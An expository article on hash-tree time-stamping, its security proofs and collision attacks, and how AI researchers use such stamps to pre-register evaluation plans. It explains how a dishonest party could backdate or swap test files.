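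The software project Sigstore runs a public log called Rekor. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) compares Rekor with OpenTimestamps and with Santos's own system, which records changes to AI-written code on a test version of a blockchain connected to Ethereum. An entry in Santos's system would cost an estimated 0.18 to 0.35 cents in fees. Santos nevertheless recommends Rekor or OpenTimestamps to people who only need time-stamps, because both are free and more mature. An operator can enter an invented record in any of these systems, and the entry would prove only that the record existed by that time.

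### How precise an anchor is

An anchor (a widely copied public record that contains a root) can only be as precise as its publication schedule. A weekly newspaper can date a file to within about a week. Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes on average, but the wait for the next block exceeds 22 minutes about one time in nine, and the OpenTimestamps servers may wait longer to save on fees.

The block's own time can also be wrong. The miner who creates a block sets its time, and other computers accept it if it is no more than two hours ahead of their clocks and not too far behind recent blocks. Anyone who needs to prove that one event came before another should therefore leave a margin of several hours.

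*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* left no such margin for the three late stamps mentioned earlier. Their blocks came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the study's own logs support the order. The study used OpenTimestamps and measured whether official corrections to EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers had reached the datasets developers use for training. The steps with late stamps were grading how serious the errors were, searching the web for copies of them, and comparing a legal language model with its base model.

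Nothing here suggests that the plans were written afterwards. One would expect delays of this size if someone submitted a hash and immediately started work. The remedy would have been to wait for the block before starting work, preferably until the next morning.

Another deviation in the same study is more instructive, I think, for people who write AI tests.

The search rule for the legal dataset failed a check, with 24 correct results out of 30. The study then lengthened the rule but didn't stamp the new version. The study's headline figure, that 95.5% of the testable errors remain uncorrected in that dataset, depends on the new rule. The stamp on the original plan is valid but doesn't cover this rule.

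Researchers sometimes stamp only the later versions of a document. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of reusing training data, has six versions of its plan, but only versions 4, 5 and 6 have their own OpenTimestamps receipts. The stamped list that accompanies version 4 mentions the first three, so the ledger can at best show that they existed by the date of version 4.

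### Git dates and private records

Many AI researchers keep their plans and test files in git, a program that records versions of a project. Each saved version, or commit, has a date and includes the hash of the commit before it. A git history is therefore a linked chain, which is easy to mistake for a chain of time-stamps.

Haber and Stornetta's scheme works because strangers hold the neighbouring certificates. In a git repository, all the links belong to one person, and nobody else has a copy until she shares one. She can give a commit any date, and she can change an old file and rebuild every later commit in seconds. A tag, which is a name attached to a particular commit, doesn't help because she can move it.

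Zhang (2026) relies on a tag of this kind in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which asks models to work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one in which force is proportional to speed. Under the heading "Irreversible Pre-Registration", Zhang describes writing a hash of each plan into the plan's file and tagging the commit. Software then recomputes the hash whenever somebody changes the project, and rejects the change if the new hash differs from the recorded one.

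The hash and the tag are useful against accidental changes and against a colleague who quietly edits a criterion. They cannot stop the project's owner from writing a new plan after seeing the results, inserting the new hash and rebuilding the history with an earlier date. Zhang argues that tampering would be visible in the git history, but only someone with a copy of the old history could see it. There is no sign that Zhang backdated a plan, but the hash and the tag cannot rule it out.

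*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling the git timestamp an "immutable mark". The pilot experiments ran and produced their verdicts within about 15 minutes on the evening of May 14, 2026, and the paper states that the plans were older. A git date alone is only the project's own claim about when the plans were written. The paper also describes a program meant to block publication if no older plan existed, but concedes that the program isn't connected and that there is no evidence it ever was.

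Uploading the commits to a site such as GitHub helps, because the site records when it received them. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested whether a model admits that a database query never returned. Rocchia tagged the plan locally on October 13, but its first outside date is the upload to GitHub on October 14, which was still before the measured runs started. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a study of the systems that run AI agents, lists both kinds of date for its plans and attributes the commit times to the committer and the upload times to GitHub's log. Readers then have to trust GitHub instead of the researchers, much as they would trust the signer of an RFC 3161 stamp.

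The Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, similarly provides a date recorded by an outside party. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files there at four points between October 13 and 16, 2026. Amendments between those points went into a private repository, so readers must again trust the researchers for their exact times.

A published hash with a private date is also weak evidence. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four studies of the prompts and settings around language models. For the first three, they give freeze times to the second, such as 06:53:11 UTC on September 30, 2026, but the only record of these times is in their private repository. Xu and Chen say the hashes let a reader check which file they froze, but not when. The plan for the fourth study has an outside date because they registered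 it with the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on November 3, four minutes before freezing it in their repository.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) is a study of AI agents that modify themselves. The study's decision rule was fixed in a private repository two days before the run, a registration the paper calls "self-asserted". The plan for the next study is to send a hash to a public service such as OpenTimestamps before the run begins.

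That would have worked with a gap of two days, but some projects move faster. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which tests a model that turns questions into database queries, reports commit times for its plans and first results, which it describes as its own records. One plan precedes its result by three minutes, and another has the same commit time as its result, 21:45. Bitcoin blocks are too far apart to show a three-minute gap. A signed stamp could record it if the reader trusts the signer. Without a trusted signer, the researchers would have to wait longer between committing the plan and starting the run.

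## What the security proofs assume

In 1991 Haber and Stornetta wrote that they could prove their linking scheme secure if one-way "claw-free" permutations exist, but they didn't print the proof. A permutation here shuffles all the strings of a given length. Two permutations f and g are claw-free if nobody can feasibly find inputs a and b with f(a) = g(b). The cryptographer Ivan Damgård had already built collision-resistant hash functions from such permutations, so Haber and Stornetta were in effect claiming that collision resistance is enough to make the scheme secure.

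Haber and Stornetta doubted that anything weaker than collision-free hash functions would do. Weaker functions, which are slightly easier to construct, are enough for digital signatures because a signer has every reason to choose a good one. But a dishonest time-stamping service has reason to choose a function for which it knows some collisions.

Just's fork attack refuted the claim for the protocol as printed, since the conspirators never need a collision. But publishing the roots exposes forks, and most people considered the claim settled with that repair. In 2004 the Estonian cryptographers Buldas and Saarepera tried to supply the missing proof in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes*, where they called the belief "almost a folklore-knowledge". They found that the existing definition of security was wrong, and that the usual kind of proof cannot work with a better definition.

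### A definition that no scheme can meet

A proof that nobody can forge a stamp requires a definition of forgery, and Haber and Stornetta offered one in 1997. In their definition, a forger sends some hashes to the service and receives certificates for them. He succeeds if he can then produce a valid certificate for a hash he never sent.

This sounds reasonable, but Buldas and Saarepera defeated it with a single extra hash. The forger picks x and z₀ at random, computes

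x₀ = h(x, z₀)

and sends only x₀. The service returns the hashes that lead from x₀ to the published root. The forger adds z₀ to the front of that list, which now leads from x to the root, although he never sent x.

This is a forgery under the 1997 definition, but it deceives nobody about the date, because the forger did have x before the root was published. The testing institute does the same thing when it builds a tree of its 1,000 questions and sends the service only the root. Because the definition leaves out what the forger computed beforehand, it classes ordinary use as forgery.

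### Roots prepared in advance

Buldas and Saarepera based their own definition on a story about a stolen patent. Bob steals inventions and has an accomplice at the time-stamping service. Together they publish a few roots, which they can calculate however they like. Later, Alice writes a description of her invention and has it stamped. When the invention becomes public, Bob puts his own name on her description, hashes the result and searches for a list of hashes that leads from it to one of his old roots. If he finds one, his version has an earlier date than hers.

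A dishonest testing institute could use the same plan. In March, the institute and the service publish a specially prepared root R with no questions under it. In December, the institute studies a new model, finds where it fails and writes 500 questions about those failures. The new file has the hash c41d. If the institute can find hashes that lead from c41d to R, the questions will seem to be nine months old, and readers will believe that nobody wrote them with this model in mind.

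This would require a collision if R came from an honest tree, because a new route from c41d could join the old tree only at a collision. But if the conspirators produced R in some other way, there may be no old tree to join. A route from c41d to R then doesn't establish a collision, because it provides only one input for each hash, and a collision needs two different inputs with the same hash.

Buldas and Saarepera call a hash function chain-resistant if this plan is infeasible. Their forger works in two stages. In the first, he outputs a set P of roots and some notes for later use. Then somebody draws a new hash x, which he could not have predicted. In the second stage he gets x and his notes, and looks for a list z of hashes and a string n of zeros and ones that records on which side each hash goes. Let F(x; n; z) be the result of combining x with those hashes one after another. The function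 is chain-resistant if, for every feasible forger, the probability that

F(x; n; z) ∈ P

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the hash length k grows.

The condition that x is unpredictable is necessary because a forger who can guess the file can put his guesses in the tree in March and reveal the right one in December. Nobody can guess a file of 500 new questions, but two guesses cover a file that contains only "yes" or "no".

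The forger might also know something about x without knowing x. Suppose Alice gives a rival h(x, z) and z, but not x. He has h(x, z) stamped in March. Once x is public, he can show a valid March stamp for it, although he couldn't have worked out x at the time. Buldas and Saarepera considered a stricter definition that would rule this out, and concluded that probably no hash function can meet it. Even a perfectly random one fails. The date on the rival's stamp is correct, since x did exist in March, but the stamp doesn't show that he knew x then.

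### A hash function with a tree inside

Most security proofs in cryptography are "black-box" proofs. They show how to give a forger inputs and turn its outputs into, for example, a collision, without using any details of how the forger works. Such a proof must therefore hold for any forger, even one that no real computer could run.

Buldas and Saarepera used this by imagining a helper with unlimited computing power that builds a tree whose leaves are all the possible hashes. With three-bit hashes there are eight leaves, from 000 to 111, and with 256-bit hashes there are 2²⁵⁶. The helper announces the root and, for any leaf x, supplies the hashes that lead from x to the root. The tree already contains the hash of every file, including those not yet written, so back-dating is trivial. But the helper reveals no collisions, because Buldas and Saarepera chose the hash function so that the calculations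 in the tree never collide. With this helper, the function is collision-resistant but not chain-resistant. A black-box proof that collision resistance implies chain resistance would have to hold here too, so no such proof exists.

In *Security Proofs for Hash Tree Time-Stamping* (2013), Buldas and Laanoja also ruled out a proof that isn't black-box, using a hash function that can be written down explicitly.

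A modified hash function can be built from any good one. It reads each of its two input hashes as a whole number. If the inputs are 2j and 2j + 1, and both begin with a zero bit, it outputs j. For all other inputs, including the pair 0 and 1, it outputs a 1 followed by the original function's output.

With this function, 12 and 13 give 6, 6 and 7 give 3, and 2 and 3 give 1. A dishonest service publishes 1 as its March root. If the institute's December file has the hash 13, the list 12, 7, 2 leads from that hash to the root. Real hashes are much longer, but the method works for the half that begin with a zero bit. If the file's hash begins with a 1, the institute can add a space to the file and try again.

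The modified function is still collision-resistant. Different pairs of neighbours give different outputs, and the leading 1 keeps all other outputs separate from those, so anyone who finds a collision has also found one for the original function. Therefore, if collision-resistant hash functions exist, some of them are useless for time-stamping in trees of unlimited size, and collision resistance alone is not enough to make such trees secure.

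Nobody would use this function, because its flaw is obvious. Neither result provides a way to back-date a stamp made with SHA-256, which has no known tree hidden inside it.

### Fixing the shape of the tree

With 256-bit hashes, the route from a typical December file to the root 1 takes about 254 steps, while an honest tree of 1,000 questions has ten levels. If the verifier accepted only routes of ten steps, the forger would need a file whose hash is a number between 1,024 and 2,047, which he would never find.

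Buldas and Saarepera proposed this kind of check. Before starting work, the service publishes a limited list of positions that an entry may have in the tree. The verifier rejects a stamp with any other position, even if its hashes lead to the right root. The simplest rule is that every route from an entry to the root must have the same fixed number of steps. According to Buldas and Saarepera, no service in use in 2004 made this check, so none was provably secure.

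With the check in place, they could prove the common belief that nobody can feasibly back-date an unpredictable file if the client's hash function and the service's are both collision-resistant.

The proof turns a successful forger into a machine for finding collisions. Let him prepare his roots once. Then hand him a new file and record his answer. Rewind him to the moment after he published the roots, and hand him a different new file. Suppose that both times he claims the first place in the same four-entry tree. If the files have the hashes p and q, then

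R = H(H(p, s₁), s₂) = H(H(q, t₁), t₂),

where s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are the hashes he supplied. If H(p, s₁) and H(q, t₁) are equal, they are a collision, because p and q are different. If they are not equal, the outer step has produced R from two different inputs, which is also a collision. Taller trees work the same way. The two routes start apart and end together, so they must merge somewhere, and the point where they merge is a collision.

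This argument fails if the forger can claim a different place each time. If q is in the second place, its route is H(H(t₁, q), t₂). If t₁ is p and s₁ is q, both routes belong to one ordinary tree that contains both files, and there is no collision. A forger with 2²⁵⁶ places to choose from never needs to reuse one, but with 1,000 places he will soon have to.

### Entries that the service must already know

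In 2007 Buldas and Laur, in *Knowledge-Binding Commitments with Applications in Time-Stamping*, proved a stronger result for trees with a stated upper limit of N entries. For any service, however dishonest, that runs on a feasible amount of computing power, there is a feasible procedure that takes the service's calculations up to the moment of publication and outputs a list of at most N entries. Whatever information the service receives afterwards, it has almost no chance of producing a valid stamp for an entry that isn't on the list. They call this property knowledge-binding, because before the service publishes the root, it must in effect know every entry it can ever reveal.

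Knowledge-binding suits evaluation sets better than chain resistance does. Chain resistance treats future files as random draws and averages over them, so a scheme could satisfy it and still make one particular file easy to back-date. Questions that an institute writes in December because a model failed in a particular way are hardly a random draw. Knowledge-binding covers them too, as long as what anybody tells the service later doesn't depend on which hash function the service uses. Otherwise somebody could give the service a collision for that function.

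Buldas and Laur point out a weakness in their own proof. It shows that if a service could break the property, a program for finding collisions would have to exist, but it doesn't explain how to write that program. For a single fixed function such as SHA-1, such a program exists anyway, because the function has collisions and some short program prints one, even if nobody knows which program it is. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore concerns large families of hash functions from which one is picked at random. To apply it to a function in real use, we have to assume that the function is a typical member of such a family.

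Buldas and Laur also gave black-box proofs for bounded trees, which do provide a recipe. One of these proofs improves on running the forger twice by running him repeatedly, with a new file each time, until he has succeeded about 1.5 · √N times. By then, two of his successful answers probably claim the same place, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. For a tree of a million entries, this proof is about 40 times as efficient as the one from 2004.

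The limit on entries works only if the service cannot hide some of them. One solution is to include the number of entries on each side in every hash. For the four clients of March 12, the calculation becomes

A = H(1, a3f1, 7c09, 1)

B = H(1, e5d2, 90b4, 1)

R = H(2, A, B, 2),

and the service publishes R together with the number 4. A verifier who follows the route from e5d2 adds up the counts on the way and rejects the stamp if the total isn't 4. Without the counts, a service could announce 1,000 entries and keep a million in reserve, to reveal whichever suited it later.

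### An auditor in place of a limit

A service can also show its entries to an auditor, as Buldas, Laud and colleagues proposed in *Universally Composable Time-Stamping Schemes with Audit* (2005). The auditor receives the full list of hashes from each round, rebuilds the tree and compares the result with the service's root. In one version the audit comes before publication, and a root that fails is never published. In the other, the auditor checks a batch of published roots later, perhaps once a year, and warns all users if one is wrong.

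A root like the one the dishonest institute prepared in March would fail the audit because the service would have no list of hashes that produces it. The scheme also adds one bit to each hash to mark whether it is a client's entry or an intermediate result. This blocks the trick with h(x, z₀), because a value stamped as an entry can't later pass for an intermediate result. With these two additions, collision resistance is enough to prevent back-dating.

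The auditor sees only hashes, so the questions stay secret. Buldas, Laud and colleagues proved that under their strictest security standard, the report sent to the auditor can't be much shorter than the full list of hashes. For a million requests with 256-bit hashes, that is about 32 megabytes, which may have been a nuisance in 2005 but is trivial now. The scheme also depends on an honest auditor. Buldas, Laud and colleagues suggested using several auditors and publishing the root that most of them approve, which works if more than half are honest.

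### How much security the proofs deliver

A proof that shows how to turn a forging attack into a method for finding hash collisions is useful only if that method is reasonably efficient. Cryptographers measure an attack by its time-success ratio, t/δ, where t is the number of steps (each about one hash calculation) and δ is the probability of success. An attack that takes 1,000 steps and works once in 1,000 attempts has a ratio of a million.

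Buldas and Saarepera tested their theorem on a forger who makes 2¹⁶ hash calculations per attempt and succeeds once in 2¹⁶ attempts. On a computer that managed 10,000 hashes a second, each attempt would take about six seconds, and the forger could expect a false stamp after five days. Their proof turns this forger into a collision finder with a ratio of about 2⁸¹. Anyone can find a collision in a 160-bit function, the usual size at the time, with about that much work by hashing files at random. So the theorem couldn't rule out the five-day attack, even for a flawless 160-bit function. They estimated that the proof would give practical guarantees only for hashes of more than 400 bits.

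Buldas and Laanoja did the same sums for the tightest proof available in 2013. If C is the number of entries that the tree allows in each round, a forger with the ratio t/δ yields a collision finder with the ratio

t′/δ′ ≈ 14 · √C · (t/δ)^1.5.

A perfect 256-bit hash function resists collision finders up to a ratio of about 2¹²⁸. Suppose the service wants a guarantee that back-dating takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, which was then a common standard for commercial systems. Since (2⁸⁰)^1.5 is 2¹²⁰, this leaves a factor of 2⁸, or 256. So 14 · √C can be at most 256, and C at most about 330. The proof therefore wouldn't cover the institute's tree of 1,000 questions, or a service with customers all over the world.

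The guaranteed level falls only with the cube root of C, so making a tree a thousand times as large divides the level by ten. By the same formula, the guarantee is about 2⁷⁹·⁵ steps for a tree of 1,000 entries and about 2⁷⁶ for one of a million. A service that wants the modern standard of 2¹²⁸ can use a 512-bit function such as SHA-512. The formula then guarantees that level for more entries than any service will ever receive, and the proof for one question in a tree of 1,000 grows only from 320 bytes to 640.

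Buldas and Laanoja both worked for Guardtime, an Estonian company that offers time-stamps based on hash trees, and they wanted to justify shorter hashes. They could not improve the proof from collision resistance, because it was already about as tight as such a proof can be, so they assumed more about the hash function. One such assumption was pre-image awareness, which roughly means that anyone who announces a hash and later produces an input for it must have known that input when announcing the hash. The strongest assumption was that the function behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are all random.

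The table lists how many bits a hash needs for 2⁸⁰ security if routes can have up to 64 steps.

| Assumption about the hash function | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Collision resistance, proof from 2004 | 448 |
| Collision resistance, tightest proof | 312 |
| Pre-image awareness | 290 |
| A stronger form of pre-image awareness | 176 |
| Random oracle | 161 |

With a random oracle, the size of the tree doesn't matter. In December the forger has a new hash, and he can connect it to the March root only by trying new inputs until one produces a value he already had in March. Each attempt is independent of the others. Buldas and Laanoja's theorem implies that back-dating takes about 2¹²⁷ steps for a 256-bit function. Buldas and Saarepera had answered their own negative result the same way in 2004. If SHA-1 and similar functions behave like random ones, as people usually assume, then using them for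 time-stamps is justified.

But no real function is a random oracle. SHA-256 is a short public program whose every output is predetermined, and theorists have constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. *Bounded Pre-image Awareness and the Security of Hash-Tree Keyless Signatures* (Buldas, Laanoja and colleagues, 2014) gives a proof that doesn't treat the whole hash function as a random oracle. It covers trees of any size and applies to functions built from a block cipher in certain standard ways, as SHA-256 is. For 2¹⁰⁰ security and trees of up to 2⁶⁰ entries, the earlier proof from pre-image awareness required a hash output of 322 bits, while the new one requires 204. In general, the new proof requires 2s + 4 bits for 2ˢ security, so a 256-bit function provides 2¹²⁶ security. The proof still assumes that the function's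 components have no structural weakness.

One line of proof covers only 330 entries, but that isn't evidence that a forger can do anything to the 331st. None of these papers contains an attack on a time-stamping service in use. An institute can avoid most of the difficulty by limiting the height of its tree and choosing a longer hash.

Truu (2020), in *Hash-Based Server-Assisted Digital Signature Solutions*, noted that nobody had yet properly defined resistance to back-dating by a forger with a quantum computer, so the existing proofs apply only to ordinary computers. The best known quantum method would find a collision for a 256-bit hash function in about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. This is still an enormous number, and longer hashes would restore the margin.

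### An authentic root and somebody to check it

All these proofs assume that the verifier can look up the published root and that the root he finds is genuine. Buldas and Saarepera assume a public record in which nobody can overwrite an entry. Buldas, Laud and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the connection between the record and the verifier, and they mention newspapers as a real example. The assumption is easy to violate. If the developer copies the March root from a document that the institute sent him in December, the institute could have built a new tree the night before and put its root in the document, without breaking any hash function.

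The proofs also count rounds instead of days. They can establish that a file belongs to round 71, but dating the file requires knowing that the root of round 71 appeared on March 12. Buldas, Laud and colleagues separately assume that the record is updated on a regular schedule that its users know.

The record has to last as long as the dispute might, and the verifier has to run the checks that the proofs assume. The theorem about fixed positions protects only people whose software rejects other positions, and the counts in the tree help only if the verifier adds them up.

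Mike Just described what can happen without a reliable public record. If two conflicting chains turn up, both with the service's valid signature, the service can claim that someone stole its key and disown either chain or both. Even an arbitrator who disbelieves the service cannot tell which chain is real without a printed root to check them against.

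## When a hash function is broken, and how stamps are renewed

The proofs are useful only while the hash function remains secure. In 2004, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors broke MD5, a 128-bit function once in wide use, by showing how to find collisions for it. SHA-256 may be broken one day too, and people may still be arguing about old test results when it is.

Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that such a failure harms time-stamps more than payments. If a bank uses a hash function to authenticate transfers and somebody breaks the function in October, the transfers from March still stand, because the bank checked them when nobody could forge one. But people check a time-stamp long after the service issued it. A developer who examines a March stamp in December has to allow for what forgers have learned since, so a break in October casts doubt on every earlier stamp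 that relied on the function.

How much doubt a break raises depends on its kind. A forger who wants a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, can choose both files. Finding a second file that matches a hash somebody else made honestly, called a second preimage, is much harder. With a flawless 128-bit hash function, trying files at random takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a collision and 2¹²⁸ to find a second preimage.

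The practical attacks on MD5 find only collisions. An institute that honestly stamped one file under MD5 could not swap it for another today. But it could have prepared two files with the same hash before stamping, and could then present either one as the stamped file.

### Twelve winners of one election

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced a year before the election that they had correctly predicted the winner with a Sony PlayStation 3. To avoid influencing voters, they kept the name secret and published only the MD5 hash of a PDF file containing it. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. It fixes the file's contents without revealing them, and the owner can open the commitment later by showing the file.

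On the same page, they admitted that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with the published hash. The winners included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They had planned eight files but added four more, including one for Al Gore, after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced.

MD5, like SHA-256, reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each block. If two files reach the same state at the same point and continue identically, they end with the same hash. Wang's collisions required two documents that were identical apart from a few random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues could take any two beginnings and compute random-looking data for each that brought both to the same state. They repeated this until all twelve files shared the same state, which took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two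 days on one PlayStation and one PC. They hid the random-looking data in an invisible image inside each PDF, and nobody could tell from one file that there were eleven others.

A time-stamping service would not have stopped them. They signed the hash once, and the signature was valid for all twelve files. Linking the hash into a chain or printing it in a newspaper would have made no difference either.

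A dishonest testing institute could write twelve versions of its scoring rules in March, from lenient to harsh, all with the same hash, and stamp that hash. In December it would look at the new model's answers and reveal whichever version gave the score it wanted. The date on the stamp would be true, since all twelve versions existed in March, but the institute would not have chosen one before it saw the results.

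Kelsey and Kohno (2006), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, describe a way to prepare many versions with less computation. A forger claims to know which celebrities will marry in the coming year. She finds a collision between "yes" and "no" for the first celebrity, continues from the shared state, and repeats this for each remaining celebrity. Each collision doubles the number of predictions that fit her hash.

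For a set of 500 safety questions, each with either "help" or "refuse" as the right response, the institute could use 500 collisions to make one stamped hash match all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible answer keys. It could then choose every answer in the key after seeing what the model did. Finding the collisions would have taken less than three years on 2007 equipment.

In 1991 Haber and Stornetta took some comfort in the fact that a useful collision needs two meaningful documents. Of all possible strings of N bytes, only one in 2ᴺ is plain text, and they estimated that at most about one in 128ᴺ is acceptable English. A forger can get around this with a PDF file, which has room for data that no reader sees. If an institute stamps plain text files, a sceptic is more likely to notice random-looking stretches. But a forger with enough computing power can still search for collisions among innocent changes of wording.

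### A hash first and a document later

The election files all existed when the hash appeared, but Kelsey and Kohno's main attack works even if the text is written afterwards. They imagine a Nostradamus who prints an MD5 hash in *The New York Times* in early 2006 and says it covers the year's closing prices for every stock in the S&P 500 index. A few weeks after the year ends, he publishes a text with that hash. It begins with the exact prices and continues with vague prophecies that have not come true yet.

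In the method called herding, the forger does much of the work before he publishes anything. He takes 2ᵏ internal states of the hash function and finds collisions that merge them in pairs until one state is left. With k = 3, eight states become four, then two, then one. The last state gives him the hash to print. When he knows the prices, he writes them down and tries different blocks after them until one leads to any of his 2ᵏ states. He already has the blocks that lead from there to the printed hash. A larger k means more work before publication and less afterwards.

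Kelsey and Kohno calculated the cheapest balance between the two stages for several functions.

| Hash function | Blocks the forger must add | Steps for herding | Steps for a random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (128 bits) | 48 | 2⁸⁷ | 2¹²⁸ |
| SHA-1 (160 bits) | 59 | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| SHA-256 (256 bits) | 92 | 2¹⁷² | 2²⁵⁶ |

For SHA-256, the added blocks total 5,888 bytes, about two pages of text. They need not look random, because the forger can build them from a rambling passage with many interchangeable phrases.

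Kelsey and Kohno mention time-stamping services as a target. A thief could stamp hashes at regular intervals and later herd a description of a stolen invention to one of them. A dishonest institute could likewise stamp a hash in March, then herd questions written in December to it by adding a wordy appendix on methods. This time the stamp would give the questions a false date. The safeguards against specially prepared roots would not help, because the March hash is an ordinary entry in an honestly built tree.

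Herding under SHA-256 takes 2¹⁷² steps, which is more than anyone can carry out and far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed for a single collision. It will remain out of reach unless somebody finds a much faster way to produce collisions.

### What a date requires of a hash function

In *Do Broken Hash Functions Affect the Security of Time-Stamping Schemes?* (2006), Buldas and Laur showed that time-stamping does not strictly need a collision-resistant hash function if it only has to prove dates, though many people had assumed it did after the attacks on MD5. They treated the function clients use to hash their files separately from the one the service uses to build its tree.

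The clients' hash function must preserve unpredictability, which means that if nobody can guess a file in advance, nobody can guess its hash. Otherwise, a forger could guess the hash and stamp it before the file existed. Buldas and Laur proved that this property is necessary, and sufficient if the service's hash function has a strong form of chain resistance.

Preventing back-dating requires neither collision resistance nor second-preimage resistance. Their example is a good hash function altered so that it treats the last bit of every file as 1. Anyone can make two files with the same hash by changing the last bit, but the hash of an unpredictable file is still unpredictable, so back-dating is no easier than before. If an inventor stamps one of two colliding files and later shows the other, the date is still right, because he had both files when he got the stamp.

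Buldas and Laur proved that if secure time-stamping is possible at all, it is possible even with a service function that anyone can run backwards, from an output to an input that produces it.

They nevertheless advised against using MD5 to hash files. An attacker who can string 100 collisions together, as in the example of the celebrities, can pick one block from each pair at random and produce a file that nobody could have predicted, but whose hash he knew beforehand. They found no evidence against using MD5 inside the service's tree, because each step there processes only one block and leaves no room for a string of collisions. They added that none of this yet allowed anyone to back-date a meaningful document, though the election files of the following year made that less reassuring.

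An evaluation set needs a hash function that meets more than Buldas and Laur's minimum. If the last bit of the file decided whether question 500 counted, the altered function in their example would allow the institute to change that bit, and with it the score, while the date stayed correct. Readers want to know which file existed in March, so the function has to resist collisions.

### Renewing a stamp

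A stamp can still be trusted after its hash function is broken if the client renews it before the break. Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1991 that when a scheme looks likely to fail, clients should have their old certificates stamped under a new scheme. Nobody can forge a certificate until the old scheme is broken, so a certificate is genuine if the new stamp proves it existed before then.

Their instructions contained an error, which they corrected with Bayer in 1992. The client must stamp the document and the certificate together, and not the certificate alone. The certificate identifies the document only by its old hash. Once somebody can find another document with that hash, a new stamp on the certificate supports the other document just as well. (Bayer and colleagues speak of collisions here, but a forger who starts after the break needs a second preimage.)

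The institute's stamp of March 12, 2026 covers a file whose SHA-256 hash is e5d2, and the certificate contains the hashes that lead from e5d2 to that day's published root. Suppose that in spring 2034 cryptographers publish an attack on SHA-256 that is worrying but still impractical.

On June 1, 2034, the institute puts the file and the certificate into one archive. It hashes the archive with SHA3-512, a function of a different design, and gets 4f7a. It sends 4f7a to a service that uses SHA3-512 throughout and receives a second certificate. In 2036, somebody learns to find second preimages for SHA-256.

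A developer who questions the date in 2037 begins with the newer stamp. He hashes the archive with SHA3-512, gets 4f7a and follows the second certificate to the root of June 1, 2034. This shows that the file and the first certificate both existed by that day. He then checks the first certificate with SHA-256, as he would have in 2026. Since nobody could forge such a certificate before 2036, he can accept the date of March 12, 2026.

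If the institute rewrites 20 questions in 2037 and adjusts the new file so that its hash is e5d2, the first certificate will match it. But an archive containing the new file will not have the hash 4f7a. If the institute had followed the 1991 instructions and stamped only the certificate in 2034, the rewritten file would pass every check.

A renewal after the break would be too late, because it would prove only that the file existed in 2037. Renewal also does not expose an institute that had two files with the same hash from the beginning, since the institute can renew both. The service cannot renew stamps for its clients because it never had their files, so somebody at the institute has to remember to do it, perhaps years after the people who wrote the questions have left. An easy precaution is to stamp two hashes of the file at the start, from functions of different designs, so that a forger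 needs a substitute file that matches both.

Later researchers turned the idea into schemes for archives that must last for decades. Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, noted that many of these schemes had no formal analysis, and provided one for a scheme that uses only hashes. They found that its security level degrades cubically over time. If that means the loss is proportional to the cube of the time, an archive that lasts ten times as long loses a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits of security, which a somewhat longer hash makes up for.

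### SHA-256 and the discoveries of 2026

By 2024 cryptographers had produced collisions for a version of SHA-256 cut down from 64 steps to 31, but not for the full function. Quantum computers would help a forger only moderately. The best known quantum method for finding collisions takes about 2⁸⁵ steps and needs enough memory to hold about 2⁸⁵ hashes. Finding a second preimage would take about 2¹²⁸ quantum steps instead of 2²⁵⁶ ordinary ones.

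Signatures are far more exposed, because most time-stamping services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could work out the secret keys of both. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST plans to replace signature schemes and the methods computers use to agree on secret keys.

AI systems made this more urgent in the autumn of 2026, with two sets of findings that are easy to confuse. On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) assessed these results and remains confident in the standards. The lattice results do not affect SHA-256.

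The other findings are secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on December 2 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, urged the owners of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers, but they did not name an algorithm.

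The public clues point to elliptic curves:

- The NSA told operators which algorithms to look for in their systems. The examples, which Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes, include most elliptic curves and several other public-key methods, but no hash function.
- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go.
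- According to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026), Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting keys on one such curve, P-256, from the authorities that certify websites. The change takes effect on March 15, 2027, and Google has not explained it.

Soghoian (2026) collects more such hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warns that they may be inaccurate. Matishak and Martin also note that the NSA's guidance does not say anyone has broken the algorithms it lists.

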